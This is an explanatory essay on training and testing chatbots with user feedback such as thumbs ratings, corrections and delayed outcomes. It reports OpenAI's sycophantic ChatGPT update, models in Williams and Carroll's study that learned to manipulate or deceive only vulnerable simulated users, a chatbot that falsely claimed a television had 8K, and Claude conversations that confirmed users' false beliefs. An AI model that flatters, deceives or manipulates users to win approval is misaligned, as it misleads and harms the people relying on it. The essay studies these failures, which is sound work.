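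A new signal can have this effect even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1.5 points higher on thumbs. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. (OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these are invented.)

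The two posts don't quite agree about how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. The first describes them as part of how OpenAI usually trains its models, while the second calls them an "additional" signal in this update. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them less directly before, but neither post makes this clear.

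Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed less to the sycophancy than people often assume. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, said that each change "may have played a part", and published no comparison of the model with and without the ratings. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The episode shows that a company can release a badly sycophantic model despite having plenty of user feedback to learn from, but how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings remains unknown.

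The episode is better evidence about testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers inside the company said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' positive response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

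Users' approval helped both to train the model and to test it. If people like an answer for agreeing with them, training on their ratings makes the model agree more, and testing it on similar ratings makes this look like progress. The few expert testers were useful because they judged something else, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

Users' feedback had some use as a warning, however. OpenAI was monitoring this feedback, along with other signals, during the weekend when it realised something had gone wrong. The company doesn't say in its posts whether the warning came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or from what people wrote.

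OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and let volunteers try some models before launch.

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That sign is weaker than it seems. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approving replies made people more willing to consult the same adviser again, so a tenant may come back because the advice worked or because it was pleasant to hear.

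Users have continued to influence ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI announced that it would make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question", because people had found it too formal. The announcement is quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, so it was at least measuring the problem by then, but it gave no figures in the announcement.

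### Approval from simulated users

In laboratory experiments, researchers can isolate the effect of approval by training a model on that signal and seeing what it learns. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) did this with simulated users in settings that resembled practical chatbot uses. The models reliably learned to get good feedback by manipulating or deceiving the users who were vulnerable to it.

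Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Average ratings are a poor way to detect this selective manipulation. If it raises approval among the vulnerable 2% from 50% to 100%, overall approval rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and would otherwise have to recognise the problem in one or two conversations.

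Because the researchers decided how their simulated users would respond, the experiment can't show how often this happens with real people. It does show that a model can learn such behaviour from approval alone, without anyone asking for it, even when most users have good experiences.

### What a correction adds to a thumb

A thumbs-down shows that the user was displeased, while a written correction can also show why. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the value of this extra information by giving models three kinds of feedback on the planted errors. The least informative kind was a short reply such as "Wrong" or "Nope", which is close to a thumbs-down.

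| Feedback | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the models only that they were wrong gave both roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction. It hurt the large model on errors that swapped cause and effect. The model fixed 84.8% of these without feedback but only 79.6% when told it was wrong, perhaps because it looked for the error in the wrong place. The cause-and-effect result comes from only about a hundred questions. In all these tests, an AI with access to the correct answer wrote the feedback. Real users' corrections are sometimes wrong, so the table shows only how much a correction helps when the user is right.

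No one has collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and corrections from the same users about the same answers, then trained one copy of a model on each. Liu and colleagues came closest. Besides training on rewrites, they trained Vicuna with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad. They marked each answer by whether the user had praised it or complained about it, and ignored the details of what the user had said. For the two sources of chats, KTO training left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged, at 6.09 and 6.15, and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 and 24.3.

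Training on rewrites that used the user's complaint did better than KTO on MT-Bench, scoring 6.68 and 6.86, but about as badly on WildBench. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites, while KTO learned only from the older chatbots' original answers, so much of the MT-Bench difference probably comes from the stronger model's writing rather than from the complaints.

Training on praise can also teach a model behavior that its developer doesn't want. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In the examples they read, users congratulated a model for not refusing an improper request. Many of these users in LMSYS were trying to break the model's safety rules, and used praise to encourage it. Their praise is still honest and well informed, because they know exactly what they want and have seen that the answer provides it.

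Thumbs and corrections also have different effects when the user likes a wrong answer. If the assistant wrongly tells a tenant that a broken boiler has ended the lease, the tenant may well give it a thumbs-up and is unlikely to write a correction. Training on thumbs then reinforces the mistake, while training on corrections leaves it uncorrected. If the assistant gets the law right and the tenant objects, both signals count against a correct answer. The written objection could do more damage because it also supplies a false claim for the model to learn in place of the true one. But unlike a thumbs-down, it gives the developer a claim to check against the statute before training.

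## Judgements given after the answer has been used

The asker learns the outcome only after using the answer. A tenant who rates or corrects the answer on reading it doesn't yet know whether the landlord will agree, so an immediate rating is partly a forecast.

### Training on simulated outcomes

An assistant can influence the user's forecast, which makes errors in it especially harmful in training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two ways of valuing an answer:

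Foresight value = average of U over the outcomes the user expects after reading the answer

Hindsight value = average of U over outcomes drawn from a source that hasn't seen the answer

U is how much the user benefits from what happens after they act. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a choice that turns out better. In Lang and colleagues' model, judges couldn't see part of what the AI had already done, whereas a user judging in foresight has to judge something that hasn't happened yet.

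Letting people suffer the results of bad advice in order to collect better ratings would be slow and often unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results. In an online shop, their method works like this:

1. A chatbot gets a table of three products, with the price and eight features of each. A simulated customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.
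2. The customer, played by a language model, talks to the chatbot and then buys one product or nothing.
3. A second use of a language model, as a simulator, produces the outcome. In the main version, the customer learns only whether the product they bought meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such visits and picks the better service. The choice becomes one training example.

The researchers collected 10,000 training examples each for the shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. They also trained chatbots on choices made without step 3, as in ordinary training on immediate ratings.

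The study measured true benefit separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives results for the shop, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Simulated customer's rating | True benefit |
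|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with a large model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In one conversation, the customer needed 8K resolution, and the cheapest television, at $1,010, had no stated resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed this television had 8K, so the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K.

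Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, both built on Llama 3 8B, with 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
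|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first ratings would have considered the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with true benefit.

These participants were role-playing, and they learned the outcome from a sentence on a screen about the one feature the researchers had told them to care about. Real outcomes are rarely so clear. People who didn't buy anything got no new information, so the second rating couldn't show that a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase.

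The method depends on the simulator, but even the weaker simulator preserved most of the improvement. The simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims about what the product can do, so exaggerating doesn't help the chatbot. But a shop is easy to simulate when a table lists every feature. For the lease, a simulator would have to predict how a particular landlord would react and perhaps how a court would rule. If it made the same mistake as the assistant, treating a broken boiler as enough to end a lease, the simulated landlord would give in and training would reinforce the mistake.

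The simulated customers seem realistic, at least in this shop. In a separate test of ten scenarios with 30 people each, the model's preferred shop always matched the majority's, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are so few that a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts.

### When Claude's users acted on its advice

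Real users sometimes return to a conversation and describe what happened after they used the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, looked for such reports. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for what it calls disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't reflect their values.

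One Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one then rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

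Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as an action based on a false belief or an expression of regret. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100 and taken actions at odds with their values in about one in 5,600.

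Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted moral judgments that weren't their own.

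The researchers often identified these harmful actions by the user's regret, so low ratings were to be expected and don't establish that people correct their ratings once they have acted on bad advice. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me" in the chat. Anyone who regretted sending such a message but never reopened the chat wouldn't appear in this group.

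The users with false beliefs are a harder problem for delayed verdicts. Some had ended relationships, moved house or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. Experience doesn't correct a belief that can explain any result. A tenant who is sure the landlord broke the lease may take the landlord's refusal as further proof of bad faith and still think the answer was right.

Without following people up, researchers can show which kinds of conversation users approve of and that some later regret what they did, but not how often advice turned out badly. This analysis treated each conversation separately, so it missed anything the user reported in a new chat. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

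A developer's reward model need not reproduce the apparent preference that users' thumbs ratings show for disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit such replies. They used it to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt. This neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies much, so the reward model gave little protection against them.

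### What would have happened otherwise

Even an asker who knows exactly what happened may not know whether the answer helped. In another of Liang and colleagues' simulated conversations, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and it did what they needed, so they could not tell from the outcome that they had overpaid by $180.

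METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar problem among experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Most developers who used AI worked with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from the time.

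The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and logged their own time. The researchers measured:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. According to their logs, AI had increased their time by 19%, after an adjustment for how hard they had expected each task to be.

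The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, so they weren't simply bad at judging time. They misjudged the difference that AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task. Suppose a developer logs 120 minutes for a task done with AI. The developer can only imagine how long it would have taken without AI. If AI added 19%, the answer is about 101 minutes, but a developer who believed that AI had saved 20% would imagine 150.

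AI may also have made the work feel faster by making it easier. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort. Developers who valued this may have had good reason to like the tool, even though they misjudged its speed.

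The trial is indirect evidence about judgements of single answers, because the developers judged a tool's effect over many tasks. They could usually tell whether code was good enough, since colleagues reviewed it before it went into the project. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn that people working on small or unfamiliar projects might well have been faster with AI.

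The slowdown found in the first trial is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

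METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but can't say by how much. As more people come to rely on a tool, fewer will work without it, which makes it harder to check whether their enthusiasm is justified.

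In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, because a question about speed would not account for work they would not have done without AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data that wouldn't have been worth the time before. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, but METR sees reasons to doubt that the gains are so large. These workers, too, had to compare their work with what they would have done without AI.

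### Whether people keep what they get

Developers can also look at what people do with an answer, without surveying them. Cursor does this with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit as they type and lets them accept it by pressing the Tab key. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company trains the model on which suggestions people accept and reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions several times a day so that it can learn from reactions to the current one. ZenML's summary of the method (2025) gives a turnaround of one and a half to two hours.

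According to ZenML, the aim is to show a suggestion only when the chance that the programmer will accept it is above a threshold. A simple reward can produce that behaviour. If the model earns a points for an accepted suggestion, loses b points for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent, then a suggestion is worth making when:

P(accept) > b / (a + b)

With a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1 (invented values), the threshold is 25%.

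Cursor says that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but see fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303, so the number they ignore would fall from 700 to 487. That is a real improvement for the programmers using the model, and they are the right people to judge it.

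But accepting a suggestion is still an early judgement. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. In that time, a programmer can see that the code looks like what they meant to write, but a fault may not appear until much later. A record of whether the code was still there a month later, or had passed its tests, would be closer to a judgement of the outcome.

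Keeping an AI answer doesn't prove that it was good. Workers surveyed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, said they keep about two-thirds of AI output with at most minor edits. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing isn't a direct measure of quality, and it found no consistent relationship between editing and the time people said they had saved. People may leave a mediocre paragraph alone because nobody will read it closely, or rework a good one because it matters to them.

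### The costs of waiting

Cursor can collect its verdicts in seconds, but the tenant may wait weeks for the landlord's reply. By then, the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the answer. Tenants also have little reason to come back and report, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose an answer works for 700 of 1,000 tenants and fails for the other 300, and that 4% of the first group and 12% of the second respond to a follow-up message. The developer would receive 28 reports of success and 36 of failure, and would estimate a success rate of 44% instead of 70%. Paying a random sample of users to report back would reduce this error, but it would cost more than collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

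It is also unclear how much credit the answer deserves. The landlord may have agreed because of the letter, or because another tenant was already waiting to move in. A single tenant can't tell which, but a developer could randomise which of two answers each tenant gets, as METR randomised tasks, and compare the results. If one answer works 60% of the time and the other 50%, the developer needs nearly 400 outcomes for each answer to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, whereas a lawyer might see which answer was better by reading them once.

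Some consequences arrive after any reasonable follow-up. Liang and colleagues show how much a verdict can miss if it comes after N periods. When each period's result counts for γ times as much as the one before, later events can change the comparison between two answers by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in a single period. Suppose they are one point apart and each period is a week. With γ = 0.9, the limit falls from 9 points for a verdict in the first week to 5.9 after four weeks and 0.4 after thirty. With γ = 0.99, it falls only from 99 points to about 73 after thirty weeks. Waiting therefore helps most when the important results come early. A tenant who gets out of the lease in March but receives a bad reference two years later would already have given the answer a good delayed verdict.

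Other consequences never reach the asker. The benefit in Liang and colleagues' model is the user's own, which is also what most follow-up surveys would measure. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, the person who didn't get an apology didn't rate the chatbot. If the landlord gives in because of a law that doesn't apply, the tenant has good reason to approve of the answer, but the landlord, who loses the rent, can't rate it.
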